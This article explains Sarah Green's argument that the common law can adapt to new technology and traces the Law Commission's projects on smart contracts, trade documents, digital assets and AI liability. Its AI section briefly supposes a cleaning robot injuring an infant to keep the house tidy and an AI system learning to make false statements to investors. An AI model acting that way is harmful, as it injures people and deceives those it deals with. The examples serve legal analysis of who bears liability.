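# Sarah Green on the common law's capacity to adapt to new technology, and its bearing on AI liability

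## Sarah Green, the Law Commission and the case for gradual legal change

Sarah Green is a legal academic and former software developer who was Law Commissioner for Commercial and Common Law from 1 January 2020 to September 2024. The Law Commission is the independent statutory body that reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reforms to government. Green led its projects on smart contracts, electronic trade documents and digital assets, and during that work she came to argue that judges can adapt existing law to most new technology. In her view, Parliament should legislate only where a specific rule prevents this, and should then do little more than remove that rule.

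The argument bears on who is legally responsible when software or artificial intelligence causes harm, a question Green raised but did not answer when she took office. If courts can settle it by extending existing rules, Parliament can wait until a particular rule fails before legislating. Otherwise, some injured people will have no legal right to compensation.

### How courts change the law

The common law is law that judges make by deciding cases. Hodge (2019), in *The scope of judicial law-making in the common law tradition*, observed as a Justice of the UK Supreme Court that large parts of private law, the law governing dealings between people and companies, still come mainly from judicial decisions. Another Justice, Sales (2025), in *Certainty and Flexibility in the Law*, calls this lawmaking a by-product. A court must find a rule that decides the dispute in front of it. The judge reasons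 from principles established in earlier cases, and may apply an old rule, qualify it, or "distinguish" it by finding a difference in the facts that makes the rule inapplicable. Lower courts must then follow the higher court's decision. Incremental development is the lawyers' term for extending existing rules to new facts by small steps and by analogy with decided cases.

The Court of Appeal generally has to follow its own earlier decisions, while the Supreme Court may depart from its own. In a speech on the common law, Lord Justice Laws defended this arrangement as a balance between certainty and adaptability.

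The most famous example in English law is a Scottish case, *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932). In August 1928 a friend bought Mary Donoghue a ginger beer in a café in Paisley. The bottle was made of dark opaque glass, and a decomposed snail appeared only when the friend poured out the last of the drink. According to the Scottish Law Reports, Donoghue claimed £500 from the manufacturer for shock and illness. Because her friend had bought the drink, she had no contract to sue on. The manufacturer's lawyers argued that outside a contract a maker owed consumers no duty of care, unless the product was dangerous in itself or the maker knew of the danger. A Scottish appeal court had rejected near-identical claims involving mice in 1929. On 26 May 1932 the House of Lords, then the highest court of appeal, ruled by three to two that if Donoghue's allegations were true, the manufacturer had owed her a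 duty of reasonable care.

Lord Atkin, in the majority, drew a common principle from older decisions about a hairwash, a defective sack and a coal truck: people must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable injury to those whom their acts closely and directly affect. He also warned judges against stating rules more widely than a case needs, in case "the inherent adaptability of English law be unduly restricted". Lord Macmillan added that "the categories of negligence are never closed". Negligence is the civil wrong of causing harm by breaching a duty to take reasonable care. Lord Buckmaster dissented. He accepted that old principles could be applied to new conditions, but denied that judges could add to them to cover a deserving claim that fell outside them. He asked why, if the courts took one step, they should not take fifty. The five judges had the same precedents before them, but could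 not agree on when a court was extending existing law and when it was inventing new law. Their decision came nearly four years after the drink, and did not settle whether it had contained a snail.

Parliament, by contrast, sets statutory rules in advance and in fixed words, and an Act prevails where it conflicts with the common law. Sales attributes this difference to democratic authority, because an elected legislature can change the law outright, whereas judges have to justify each change from principles already accepted. Sales quotes a former colleague, Lord Sumption, who said that the flexibility of case law makes it less certain and less accessible to non-lawyers.

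### What the Law Commission does

The Commission's job is to find where the law needs deliberate change and work out what that change should be. Under the *Law Commissions Act 1965* (1965), it has a chair, who must be a judge of the High Court or Court of Appeal, and four other Commissioners. The Lord Chancellor appoints them for up to five years. They must keep the law under review with a view to its "systematic development and reform". Some projects belong to the Commission's periodic programmes of reform. Others are one-off projects that the government sends to it, which the Law Commission (2025) calls "Ministerial references".

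According to the Law Commission's *How we work*, the Commission usually starts a project by agreeing its scope with the relevant government department. Staff then study the area, compare other legal systems and talk to the people the law affects. They publish a consultation paper that sets out the existing law, its defects, and the arguments for and against possible solutions. After analysing the responses, the Commission submits a final report, with a draft Bill if needed. Only Parliament, or the Senedd in Wales, can turn the recommendations into law.

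This process often ends in a draft Bill, but the 1965 Act allows proposals "by means of draft Bills or otherwise". A Commissioner who concludes that judges should handle a problem is therefore still doing the job. A final report may also be advice to government or a scoping report.

The reports are the collective work of the Commission. A Commissioner leads each project, but all the Commissioners meet with the chair to review one another's work. The best evidence of Green's personal views is therefore what she has said and written under her own name.

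### From software to law reform

Green studied law at Balliol College, Oxford, took a further degree in industrial relations, and joined the consultancy Accenture as a coder during the dotcom boom. Sanders (2020), a barrister who interviewed her for *Counsel* magazine, describes in *Smart law* an intense three-week "Code School" in Chicago, followed by work on websites for the Sony PlayStation 2. Green readily admitted that her technical knowledge was out of date by 2020, but she had kept a grounding in what she called the "logical architecture" of code.

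Green then became an academic. The University of Bristol's *Professor Sarah Green appointed as new Law Commissioner* (2019) lists a lectureship at Birmingham from 2001 to 2010, a chair in the law of obligations at Oxford, and a chair in private law at Bristol from 2017. She wrote about virtual currencies, smart contracts, the sale of digitised goods and wage theft. In *Legally speaking*, an interview for her old college, she told Bacon that she would sometimes teach crime, tort, agency, contract and medical law in a single day, and that she found this breadth invaluable as a Commissioner.

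Green left a few months before her five-year appointment ended. In the Law Commission's *Professor Penney Lewis reappointed as Commissioner*, which also announced her departure, she said she was particularly proud of the reforms on electronic trade documents, digital assets and arbitration. David Hertzell led her team until her successor, Solène Rowan, a contract scholar at King's College London, took office on 8 September 2025. The Commission published its discussion paper on AI in July 2025, after Green had left and before Rowan started.

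Green returned to Bristol and became a consultant, first at D2 Legal Technology and later at the law firm CMS, where she works on digital assets, decentralised finance and AI. She is also an independent arbitrator and mediator and, according to SCL's *Sarah Green*, specialises in crypto and blockchain disputes. She sits on the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group chaired by the Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge in England and Wales. The group publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology. According to Chambers' *About Sarah Green*, she contributed to the taskforce's report on civil liability for AI harms.

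### Her starting position in 2020

Green told a House of Lords committee that her team had begun the digital assets project "unsure" whether legislation or common law development would serve better (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). Two and a half years of discussion with technologists, users, lawyers and judges persuaded them that the common law was the better route.

The interview with Sanders in early March 2020 fits that recollection. Green described her mission as "updating and modernising the law" for the digital age, and much of the conversation concerned what the law had not yet settled. A week earlier, Singapore's Court of Appeal had decided *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades that had gone wrong. Green used the case to raise questions about smart contracts, which are programs that can carry out legally enforceable obligations without human intervention.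 She asked how the parties form such a contract, whose knowledge counts if the code contains a mistake, and whether the programmer's does. She also asked whether a court will enforce a dispute procedure built into the software, and whether it can rectify the contract afterwards. All these questions concern how existing contract doctrines apply to code. That suggests she expected existing contract law to provide the framework, though she did not claim at that point that it already provided the answers.

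Later that year the Law Commission announced its work on smart contracts and digital assets in *Adapting English law for the digital revolution*. It had paused the smart contracts project while the UKJT prepared a legal statement, and now proposed to build on that statement. It listed as open questions when a contract written in code binds the parties, how a court should interpret it, and what follows if the code does not perform as intended. On trade documents, it had already found that legislation more than a century old was holding business back. On the accepted understanding, nobody could "possess" an intangible digital file, so such a file could not be a document of title, the kind of document that gives its holder a claim to goods or money, under the Bills of Exchange Act 1882.

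Green's comment in the announcement referred to "lingering uncertainties about whether and how English law can accommodate" the new technologies. The announcement nonetheless described two different problems. Nobody was sure how the law applied to smart contracts, which a court could in principle settle, whereas lawyers knew how it applied to trade documents and the result was commercially useless. When she was appointed in 2019, Green spoke of work that could "help unlock obstacles to business". Five years later she recommended to peers a Bill she called "a very small unlocking provision".

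She said much less about AI. Sanders reports that Green's "wish list" of possible projects included product liability for malfunctioning software and the use of AI in recruitment and in disclosure, the stage of a lawsuit at which the parties hand over relevant documents. She cited studies from the Oxford Internet Institute which found that recruitment algorithms trained on historical data could entrench past discrimination. She had also started an "AI and emerging tech incubator" inside the Commission and hoped to make it a standard stage of every project, so that each team would consider how technology might affect its subject. Around the start of 2021 she told Bacon that it was "inauthentic to pretend that humans are still making all the decisions", but that the study of algorithms should supplement conventional legal analysis, which was still just as relevant. She expected robots to take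 part, but said they were "not taking over".

In these remarks, Green identifies AI liability as a problem worth the Commission's time, but she does not claim that existing law can solve it. The Commission took up one item on the list in October 2026, two years after she left, with a consultation paper on product liability.

### A test with three possible results

Green's statements between 2020 and 2024 can be read as a three-part test that a law reformer could apply to any new technology, though she did not set it out in that form herself.

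Green argues that reformers should leave a matter to the courts if existing principles can cover the new facts. She gave her reasons to Fee in *‘Third category thing’*, a 2023 interview for the news site Forkast. An Act offers a great deal of certainty, she said, but it can take years to pass and then "ossifies" the rules, while judges can respond to quite subtle differences between platforms. She also told the peers that a statutory definition of a technology would probably be obsolete within five years. In the *Law Gazette* in September 2024, she called the common law "far better suited than statute" to follow the changing forms and uses of digital assets.

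Sometimes the legal principles are adequate but the court needs guidance on the technology. Green conceded to Fee that not every judge would have a strong grasp of how a digital asset works. She proposed a standing panel of legal and technical experts who could explain, for instance, how someone controls, transfers or destroys a particular kind of token, while leaving questions of law to the judge.

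The third result, a short statute, is for cases where a specific rule stops the common law from adapting. The clearest example is an older Act because, as Green told Fee, the common law "can't prevail over a statutory rule". A judge-made rule can have much the same effect if it is so entrenched that courts feel unable to depart from it. In either case, the new Act should only remove the obstacle, because further detail creates what Green called "hostages to fortune". The results can also be combined, and her three projects did not all have the same result.

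Green's case for restraint concerns fast-changing technology and the areas of private law that judges have long developed themselves. She does not oppose new legal duties in general. Speaking in a personal capacity about working patterns, she called for a "bold" approach and the "formulation of positive duties" to prevent unequal results, Legal Futures reported in *Working days “could be replaced by aggregated maximum time”*.

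Even there it met resistance from Lord Anderson of Ipswich, who chaired the peers' committee. He suggested that if Parliament could not fix the boundaries of a new legal category, the courts presumably could not either, and that the plan sounded like "a recipe for endless argument". Green replied that the governing principles were firm even though the Bill did not contain them, and that disputes over borderline cases would do less damage than statutory boundaries that might make no sense in ten years. This is a good answer for assets whose uses keep changing, but it is less help to someone whose case has not yet come up. Green acknowledged this when she told the committee that, without a Bill, parties "will always be waiting for the right case to come along". A bank or a trading firm can cover part of that uncertainty by contract while it waits. Donoghue had no contract with anyone, and neither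 will many people injured by AI systems.

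## Three technology projects and three different answers, 2020 to 2024

Green's first completed project dealt with parties who have a contract and can use its terms to settle many legal doubts before anything goes wrong. The Law Commission recommended no legislation for them. It recommended a detailed Act for electronic trade documents and an Act with a single operative sentence for digital assets.

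### Smart legal contracts: no new statute

A smart legal contract is a binding contract whose obligations are defined or performed by code. For example, a flight insurance contract might pay the passenger automatically when a data feed reports a three-hour delay. Contract law developed around people negotiating in human language, but in its *Smart legal contracts Advice to Government* (2021), the Law Commission examined the ordinary rules and concluded that they were adequate for smart legal contracts.

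English courts decide whether two parties have agreed by asking how their words and conduct would look to a reasonable observer. Under that test, two parties can form a contract while both are asleep, because each chose to run a program that makes or accepts offers. Castle (2022), in *Smart Contracts*, gives the example of *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case that Green had discussed in 2020. After a fault on Quoine's exchange, B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2 sued, and Quoine pleaded mistake. Under the existing rule, one party's mistake can undo a contract if the other party knew of it. Because a program has no knowledge, the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what B2C2's programmer had known, and held Quoine to the trades. The majority thus answered one of Green's questions with one adjustment to an existing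 rule, though one judge dissented and the decision does not bind English courts.

Interpretation needed a similar adjustment. Judges normally read a contract as a reasonable person with the parties' background knowledge would have understood it. For coded terms, the Commission proposed asking what they would mean to a "reasonable coder", someone who understands code. Slaughter and May's *UK Law Commission confirms flexibility of the common law* points out that this differs from asking what the code meant to a functioning computer. The difference matters when software goes wrong, for example if the flight insurance program pays nothing after a four-hour delay. If the code means whatever the computer did with it, the insurer has kept its promise. But a reasonable coder could read the program and see that it should have paid, which gives the court a basis for finding a breach.

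Remedies may take more ingenuity. A court can rescind a contract, returning the parties to where they started, or rectify it, correcting a document that misrecords what they agreed. Many smart contracts run on a distributed ledger, a database that is shared by many computers and has past entries that are hard to change. A judge may so be unable to delete a transaction, but could order the party who gained from it to reverse it with a second transfer. The Commission accepted that courts might have to be "flexible and creative" in drafting such orders, according to Legal Futures' *No need for new laws on smart contracts, Law Commission says*.

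The Commission saw no need for a statute because none of these difficulties came from a rule that prevented judges from reaching a sensible result. On its *Smart contracts* project page, it predicts only "an incremental and principled development of the common law in specific contexts". In *The law of England and Wales can accommodate smart legal contracts*, it encouraged parties to write terms that allocate the risk of faulty code and explain how the code relates to any ordinary language in the contract. That advice suits a bank with lawyers better than a consumer who clicks "accept", and the Commission acknowledged that consumer contracts might raise additional questions.

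The Commission left two areas for further work. It doubted that code could create a valid deed, a formal document that normally needs a witnessed signature. It also had difficulty deciding which country's courts and law should govern a transaction that takes place on computers around the world.

### Electronic trade documents: a statute to remove a rule

Suppose an exporter in Brazil ships coffee to a buyer in London. The carrier issues a paper bill of lading, and whoever holds it at the port can claim the coffee. The exporter can therefore sell the coffee or borrow against it while the ship is at sea, by handing over the bill. According to the explanatory notes to the *Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023*, such a transaction commonly involves 50 sheets of paper and as many as 30 parties. Yang (2021), then a researcher at the Commission, reported in *The Possession of Electronic Trade Documents*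 that only 0.1% of bills of lading were electronic in 2020.

Businesses told the Commission that the main barrier was legal. In *OBG v Allan* (2007), the House of Lords considered conversion, the civil wrong of treating someone else's property as one's own. It held by three to two that conversion does not apply to contractual rights, because they are intangible and nobody can possess them. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a company tried to keep a client's electronic database until the client paid its bill, as a garage may keep a car. The Court of Appeal held that it could not, because *OBG* was binding. Lord Justice Moore-Bick saw a "powerful case" for recognising possession of digital material but thought that Parliament should make the change. Lord Walker had similarly said in *OBG* that extending conversion would be "too drastic a reshaping" of the law.

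The Supreme Court could in theory have departed from *OBG*. But a business would first have had to risk a cargo on a test case and pursue it through the appeals, after senior judges had twice said that the change was for Parliament. The Bills of Exchange Act 1882, which governs written orders to pay money, was a further obstacle because it defined "bearer", "delivery" and "holder" in terms of possession. Judges could not replace those definitions with a different test for electronic bills.

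Traders had worked around the problem by agreeing in contracts to treat electronic bills as valid. In GTR's *Changing English law to recognise digital trade documents*, Green said that contractual rights were "all very well as long as nobody is insolvent". After an insolvency, someone with a property right is usually much better off than someone with only a contractual claim.

A United Nations model law already treated "control" of an electronic document as equivalent to possession of a paper one, but Green preferred to expand possession itself. She told GTR that judges were comfortable with possession, whereas "control" already had other associations in English law, and that expanding possession was "the least interventionist way" to reach the goal.

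Under the *Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023*, in force since 20 September 2023, a document qualifies as an electronic trade document if it contains the information that a paper trade document would contain and a "reliable system" meets five conditions. These conditions apply to the coffee shipment as follows.

| What the system must do | Effect on an electronic bill of lading |
|---|---|
| Distinguish the document from copies | The parties can tell the bill from a screenshot of it |
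| Protect it against unauthorised alteration | The exporter cannot turn 200 bags into 300 |
| Prevent more than one person from controlling it at once | The exporter cannot transfer the same bill to two buyers |
| Let the person in control prove it | The buyer can show the carrier that it controls the bill |
| End the previous holder's control on transfer | The exporter can no longer use the bill after passing it to a bank |

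Under section 3, a person can possess a document that passes this test, and it has the same effect as its paper equivalent, so the buyer in London can use it to claim the coffee. Control under the Act is a question of fact. A person who uses or transfers the document exercises control whether or not they have any right to do so, so a thief could control the bill without owning the coffee. Merely reading the document does not count as control.

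Parliament did not name any technology. A court deciding whether a system is reliable may consider its rules, its security, independent audits and any assessment by a regulator, but no single factor is decisive. The Commission's 2021 draft included a rule that whoever controls a document possesses it. The final Act omits that rule, so judges must use the existing law on possession to decide who possesses an electronic document. Kennedys' *The Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023* notes that the Commission expected the courts to fill in much of the detail. Even the most detailed of the three answers therefore depends on common law development, although Parliament had to remove the obstacle first.

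### Digital assets: a statute with one operative sentence

Unlike bitcoin, digital trade documents were exact equivalents of paper documents the law already recognised, which is why Green told the House of Lords committee that they were "an easier win".

English law traditionally divides personal property (broadly, property other than land) into two categories. Things in possession are tangible objects, such as laptops. Things in action are rights that the owner can enforce only by legal action, such as debts. In *Colonial Bank v Whinney* (1885), Lord Justice Fry said there was no third category.

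The law provides different remedies for different kinds of property. As Green explained in the Law Gazette, someone who takes another person's laptop is liable even if she does not realise that it belongs to somebody else, while someone who interferes with a debt is liable only if she does so intentionally. Green traced this difference to the physical facts. A thief can carry off a laptop but not a debt, which exists only because the law recognises it. A crypto-token is an entry on a distributed ledger that its holder usually controls with a secret cryptographic key. Nobody can touch it, but a hacker can take it and leave its owner without it.

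English judges had begun to treat such tokens as property before the Commission reported. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), the High Court froze bitcoin that an insurer had paid as a ransom, treating it as property. In *Tulip Trading* (2023), Lord Justice Birss also treated bitcoin as property in the Court of Appeal. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024), Judge Farnhill held that tether, a token designed to keep a steady price, was property although it was neither a thing in possession nor a thing in action. Green told the peers that there had "definitely" been doubt in 2021, but that five or six decisions since then had removed most of it.

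By the time of its final report, *Digital assets* (2023), the Commission regarded the law as "relatively certain". Green recalled that its team had first leaned towards treating tokens as things in possession, but some lawyers could not accept that anyone possesses a digital thing, so a third category seemed cleaner. The consultation paper had proposed that a thing in this category must consist of data, exist independently of people and the legal system, and be "rivalrous", meaning that one person's use of it prejudices everyone else's. According to the Law Commission's summary, the final report dropped the data requirement and turned the other two into non-binding indicators. A bitcoin is rivalrous, but a digital photo is not, because the sender still has it after sending it. Milk quotas and some carbon allowances might also belong in the category, although they are not digital assets in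 the ordinary sense.

The decision not to define the category left people who buy stolen tokens in good faith without a statutory rule on whether they can keep them. The Commission agreed with most consultees that these buyers should have a defence, but a statutory defence would almost certainly have required a definition of the assets it covered. The Commission therefore left the courts to develop the defence.

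The Commission also softened the wording of its draft Bill. According to Stevens & Bolton's *Digital assets one step closer to rounding those square pegs*, a thing outside both categories "is capable of being" the object of property rights in the first version, but "is not prevented from being" one in the July 2024 version. Parliament kept the later form. Under section 1 of the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, passed on 2 December 2025, falling outside the two traditional categories does not by itself stop something from being property. The section does not make bitcoin, or anything else, property, or set the rules for assets in the third category.

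The Commission's report also recommended the expert panel that Green favoured. The panel would include academics and judges, and its guidance would not bind the courts. The government accepted the recommendation, and by December 2024 the UKJT had taken on the work, with Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls, as chair. Green wrote in the Law Gazette that the panel's task was to ensure that judges "will know control when they see it".

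The Commission did not think judges could deal with everything. Lenders who take tokens as security for a loan need detailed rules, and existing statutes already protect the parties to some of these arrangements. Green told Fee that Parliament would have to update those rules. The Commission therefore asked the government to design a separate statutory scheme, a choice it said involved policy as well as law.

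### Why legislate if the courts had already moved?

Green told the peers that the judges had asked for the provision. Her team had decided to rely on the common law but worried, she said, that they "could be seen to be passing the buck", so they invited senior judges to a round table to discuss the plan. The judges were confident that they could handle the cases, but said that a short provision would help. They were thinking of the database case, in which the Court of Appeal had felt bound by the old categories.

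This is a weaker reason than the one for the 2023 Act. No court had found a way around the possession rule for trade documents, whereas first-instance judges had already gone beyond the two categories for tokens without legislation. On a strict application of Green's own test, digital assets could have been left to the courts. The Commission, in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* (2025), describes the Act as reflecting "the trajectory of recent case law" while removing a "lingering uncertainty".

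### Objections to the digital assets Bill

Lord Anderson told the Lords in May 2025 that some of those who gave evidence to the committee had approved of the Commission's approach and others had called the Bill "pointless or even dangerous" (Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, 2025).

*Is There a Point to the Property (Digital Assets etc) Bill?* (Sheehan, 2024) called the Bill "unnecessary and redundant". Sheehan, a professor of business law at Leeds, argued that the courts already recognised tokens as property and that only "a very brave Supreme Court" would reverse that. Green largely conceded the point when Lord Shamash put it to her. She said the Bill was "not absolutely necessary" but "incredibly important", and would give judges a better foundation. She added that the existing decisions did not come from the highest court and that the third category was not part of their binding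 reasoning. The Bill would save the courts a modest amount of work. The justice minister, Lord Ponsonby, told the committee that 69 paragraphs of one High Court judgment that September dealt with whether something outside the two categories could be property.

Robert Stevens, professor of English private law at Oxford, thought the Bill rested on a mistake. In *Property (Digital Assets) Bill Response* (2024), he argued that there is "no logical space for a third category", because property rights either relate to physical things or do not. He told the House of Lords committee that if holding bitcoin gives someone a right, that right is a thing in action, and if it does not, there is no property. Courts in Singapore and Australia had also classified tokens as things in action.

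Green answered that tangibility had only ever been a rough guide. In her view, the legally important question is whether a thing exists independently of the legal system, because only then can someone take it without the owner's consent. She said that tokens differ from debts in "nature rather than degree". This does not refute Stevens, who defines things in action as everything intangible, while Green reserves the term for legal claims. Louise Gullifer of Cambridge showed why the narrower definition is useful. When someone assigns the same debt to two people, priority usually goes to the one who first notifies the debtor. A bitcoin has no debtor to notify, so the rule cannot apply to it, whatever label the court chooses. Gullifer also pointed out that the Bill left judges free to follow Stevens.

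Critics objected to that freedom. The legal academics Schäfer and Hoffmann predicted more legal uncertainty in *Written Evidence*. The barrister Matthew Hoyle read the House of Lords committee a passage from a judgment given after a full trial, in which the judge said of the Bill that "it is not clear what the judge would be expected to do". Sheehan thought that businesses would prefer Singapore, where they could rely on the familiar law of things in action. When Lord Anderson raised Singapore with Green, she replied that a single decision there had not settled the argument, and that an open question was less harmful than a wrong classification. Gullifer's example supports her, since a Singaporean judge will also have to invent rules for assets that have no debtor.

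Lord Anderson saw a problem with legislating that leaving the matter to the common law would have avoided. When judges develop the law, they are taken to declare what it has always been, but this Bill would apply only from the day it took effect. In a dispute that arose before then, a lawyer could argue that Parliament would not have acted if the third category had already existed. Green said that her team had wanted to avoid a sharp line between the Bill and the case law, and that recent decisions already pointed the same way. He asked whether that made the Bill pointless, and she replied that those decisions had only modest authority. Gullifer doubted that any court would accept the lawyer's argument.

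Stevens worried mainly that Parliament would appear to endorse cryptocurrencies, which he called "flat evil" and useful mostly for fraud and tax evasion. Green had told the committee that the Bill responded to commercial behaviour that was already happening, and that property rights allow the law to deal with assets that people misuse. David Fox of Edinburgh argued that if tokens are not property, victims of fraud lose a means of recovering them.

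The government supported the Bill by citing evidence that the common law was already moving towards a third category. Sheehan's most searching criticism was that this argument was "self-referential". In *D'Aloia*, Judge Farnhill had relied heavily on the Commission's work, and so had the drafters of a similar law in Dubai. Sheehan also believed that the judge's approach mistakenly treated units of tether as separately identifiable, when they are as interchangeable as shares. Green had always intended the report to guide the courts alongside the Bill, so she regarded their use of it as the plan working. That may be a sensible way to develop the law, but a judge who adopts the Commission's analysis does not provide independent evidence that the courts would have reached the same position without it.

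## The Law Commission's 2025 AI paper and Green's disputed part in it

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* is a short discussion paper on the legal problems AI may cause. It appeared on 31 July 2025, ten months after Green left the Commission. Her projects each started from a fairly specific doubt, such as whether anyone could possess an electronic bill of lading. The AI paper instead covers private, criminal and public law, and proposes no reforms.

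### How AI could leave nobody liable

Most of the difficulties come from the autonomy, adaptiveness and opacity of modern AI systems. An autonomous system pursues an objective with little or no human control. An adaptive one learns, so its behaviour changes over time. The Commission's example is AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat professional players of the board game Go. Its developers did not teach it strategies, and in one match it made a move that expert observers thought unwise until it helped win the game. In older, rule-based software, developers wrote the rules and the same input produced the same output.

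A system is opaque if people cannot tell why it produced a particular result. Sometimes this is because the developer keeps the details secret. In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court dismissed a man's challenge to a sentence based partly on a risk score from COMPAS, a tool whose method was a trade secret. In other cases even the developers cannot explain the result, because the system is an enormous mathematical function. The Commission noted the objection that human brains are no less opaque. But a court can ask a person why they did something, and the Commission warned that a model's account of its own output is not necessarily reliable.

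An AI system has no legal personality, which means it cannot hold rights or duties, or sue or be sued. Anyone it injures must therefore find a person or company to hold responsible. The Commission was mainly concerned about liability gaps, where an AI system causes harm but no person or company is legally responsible. It thought highly autonomous and adaptive systems were most likely to produce these gaps, but found it difficult to predict where they would arise.

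One cause is the number of businesses involved. Suppose a hospital orders an AI tool for diagnosing patients. A developer adapts a large general-purpose model, a specialist firm prepares the medical data, and another company writes the surrounding software. If the tool misses a tumour, the hospital probably owes the patient a duty of care, but it may have used the tool as intended. The data firm may have contributed more to the mistake, but it is unclear whether it owes a duty to a patient it has never dealt with. The Commission pointed out that *Donoghue v Stevenson* dealt with a similar problem, though it mistakenly called Donoghue the purchaser of the ginger beer.

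Some offences also depend on what the defendant knew. The Commission imagined a company whose AI system writes to investors without human review and learns to make false statements because they persuade more of them to sign. Making such statements knowingly or recklessly is a crime, but no employee knew about them, and the company may reasonably have thought the risk was remote. In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore court asked what the programmer had known, but that approach is less useful when nobody wrote the rule that caused the harm.

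### The robot and the infant

The Commission's fullest example is a domestic robot that cleans and does minor maintenance without supervision. Its makers designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them, and they followed every applicable standard. It never injured anyone in an enormous number of tests. After a family buys one, it injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody knows why. The robot may have mistaken the infant for rubbish, or its system may have calculated that the house would stay cleaner if the infant could not make a mess.

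To win in negligence, the family must show that a defendant owed the infant a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the harm was reasonably foreseeable. The makers could argue that nobody would have foreseen the injury after so many safe tests. The Law Commission saw a difficulty with this argument, because even a very small risk can be foreseeable and the family does not have to show that anyone could have predicted exactly how the injury would happen. It is enough if it was foreseeable that a robot moving around the same rooms as an infant might hurt the infant somehow.

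The family may still lose. The makers only have to take reasonable care, so they did not breach their duty if they took every reasonable precaution. Even if they were careless, opacity could defeat the claim. If the family discovered that the makers had skipped an important test, it would still have to prove that the test would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody knows what went wrong. The family would probably need expensive expert evidence, and the developer might withhold the technical data as a trade secret.

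The Commission also wondered whether foreseeability might become too easy to prove. Every injury caused by an unpredictable system may be foreseeable because "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected". If so, the foreseeability requirement would exclude very few claims, and most cases would depend on what counts as reasonable care in building and testing a robot. Judges have long experience of setting such standards, but they would have to do it case by case.

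The Commission did not think the law was necessarily defective if nobody was liable. English law does not compensate every injury, and a human cleaner who took all reasonable care and still hurt the infant would not be negligent either. The Commission thought the question was whether a particular gap is unsatisfactory, given the law's purposes in imposing liability. This is a fair way to put the problem, but it makes the answer depend on policy. A judge can decide what a careful manufacturer would have done, but would find it much harder to conclude from existing negligence cases that a careful manufacturer should pay anyway.

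Product liability law already makes producers pay for some injuries without proof of fault, and it might help this family because the robot is a physical product. But the example covers only negligence, and the Commission doubted that the current product liability statute applied to software sold on its own.

### Why the Commission proposed nothing

Liability also depends on how people use AI. A doctor may be careless in following a mistaken AI diagnosis or in overriding a correct one. The Commission cited research by Agarwal and colleagues in which an AI system working alone correctly diagnosed 92% of chest X-ray cases, compared with 74% for radiologists working alone and 72% for radiologists with AI assistance. Such figures make it hard to say when a careful doctor should overrule the system.

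The Commission then considered how to set the duties of people who rely on AI or oversee it. It gave three options without choosing between them: the duties could "be determined iteratively by the common law", set out in guidance from regulators or industry bodies, or set by "comprehensive AI legislation" to provide clarity and certainty.

The Commission said that the paper contained no proposals because it was "intentionally high-level" and less detailed than its usual publications. It wanted to raise awareness and identify the areas "most in need of law reform". In the accompanying announcement, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, the Commission's chair, Sir Peter Fraser, called the paper a step towards future reform "where it is required". The *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) groups the paper with a scoping paper on Welsh agricultural law, and explains that scoping papers help the Commission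 to test how serious a problem is and whether law reform might solve it. The lack of proposals therefore does not mean that the Commission found existing law adequate.

The Commission discussed only one reform, giving some AI systems legal personality, which it called "perhaps radical". Companies have legal personality, as do some temples in India and a river in New Zealand. If the robot had it too, the infant's family would at least have a defendant. The Commission suggested that developers might also innovate more if the system bore the liability, and that a system that could be liable would have an incentive to avoid liability.

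But an AI system with legal personality would not be worth suing if it had no money or insurance, and its developer could use it as a "liability shield". Lawmakers would have to decide which systems qualified and set a standard of care for systems that might be better than human professionals at some tasks and worse at others. The Commission thought it unclear whether any existing system was advanced enough to justify the change. The idea interested the press more than the rest of the paper did, judging by the Legal Futures headline *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*.

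### Did Green influence the paper?

There are reasons to suspect that Green had a say in the paper. It does not assume that new technology needs new law, an assumption Green had declined to make for years, and it came from the institution where she had developed that argument. Commissioners are responsible for the Commission's reports and consultation papers. Only three were in office on 31 July 2025, including the chair, and all of them had served alongside her. Michael Workman, the paper's lead lawyer, also sat with Green on the UKJT's expert group. Steptoe, the law firm that seconded Workman to the Commission, describes Workman as a co-author. This shows that Green had a professional connection with a co-author, but not that she had a say in the paper's content.

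The evidence against her involvement is more specific. Her post was vacant when the paper came out, and Hertzell was only standing in as Senior Counsel, according to the Law Commission's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). The paper credits a central team of Laura Burgoyne as manager, Workman as lead lawyer and Saiba Ahuja as research assistant. It thanks seven other people, but not Green. The list of her work that the Law Commission published when she left contained no AI project.

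The endnotes cite the Commission's reports on automated vehicles, intimate image abuse and bribery, but nothing on smart contracts, electronic trade documents or digital assets. The omission is surprising because the paper discusses what a company "knows" when its software acts alone, and Green had raised much the same question about programmers in 2020. Anyone consciously continuing her work would have had good reason to mention it.

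The paper's position also differs from hers. In its summary of the digital assets report, the Law Commission said that it was making "very few recommendations" partly because the common law was generally flexible enough. In the AI paper, it said it was "not yet clear" that legal systems designed for people and companies would work equally well for AI. The paper's list of options also goes straight from regulators' guidance to comprehensive legislation, omitting the kind of statute Green preferred, a short Act that removes a single obstacle.

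The resemblance is real but fairly loose, and no published evidence shows that Green influenced the paper. Drafts or an account from someone who worked on it could provide such evidence. For now, the Commission's own explanation is sufficient: it was surveying a large subject and had not yet studied any part closely enough to recommend a change.

### New legislation for self-driving vehicles

The Commission has recommended substantial legislation for AI when it has studied a particular use in detail. In January 2022, it and the Scottish Law Commission called for a new Act on automated vehicles, meaning vehicles that can drive themselves for at least part of a journey. The reason, according to the Scottish Law Commission's *Self-driving cars* (2022), was that these vehicles "do not readily fit within current legal frameworks". Under the proposed scheme, if something went wrong while a vehicle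 was driving itself, the company that had obtained its authorisation would face regulatory sanctions. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024.

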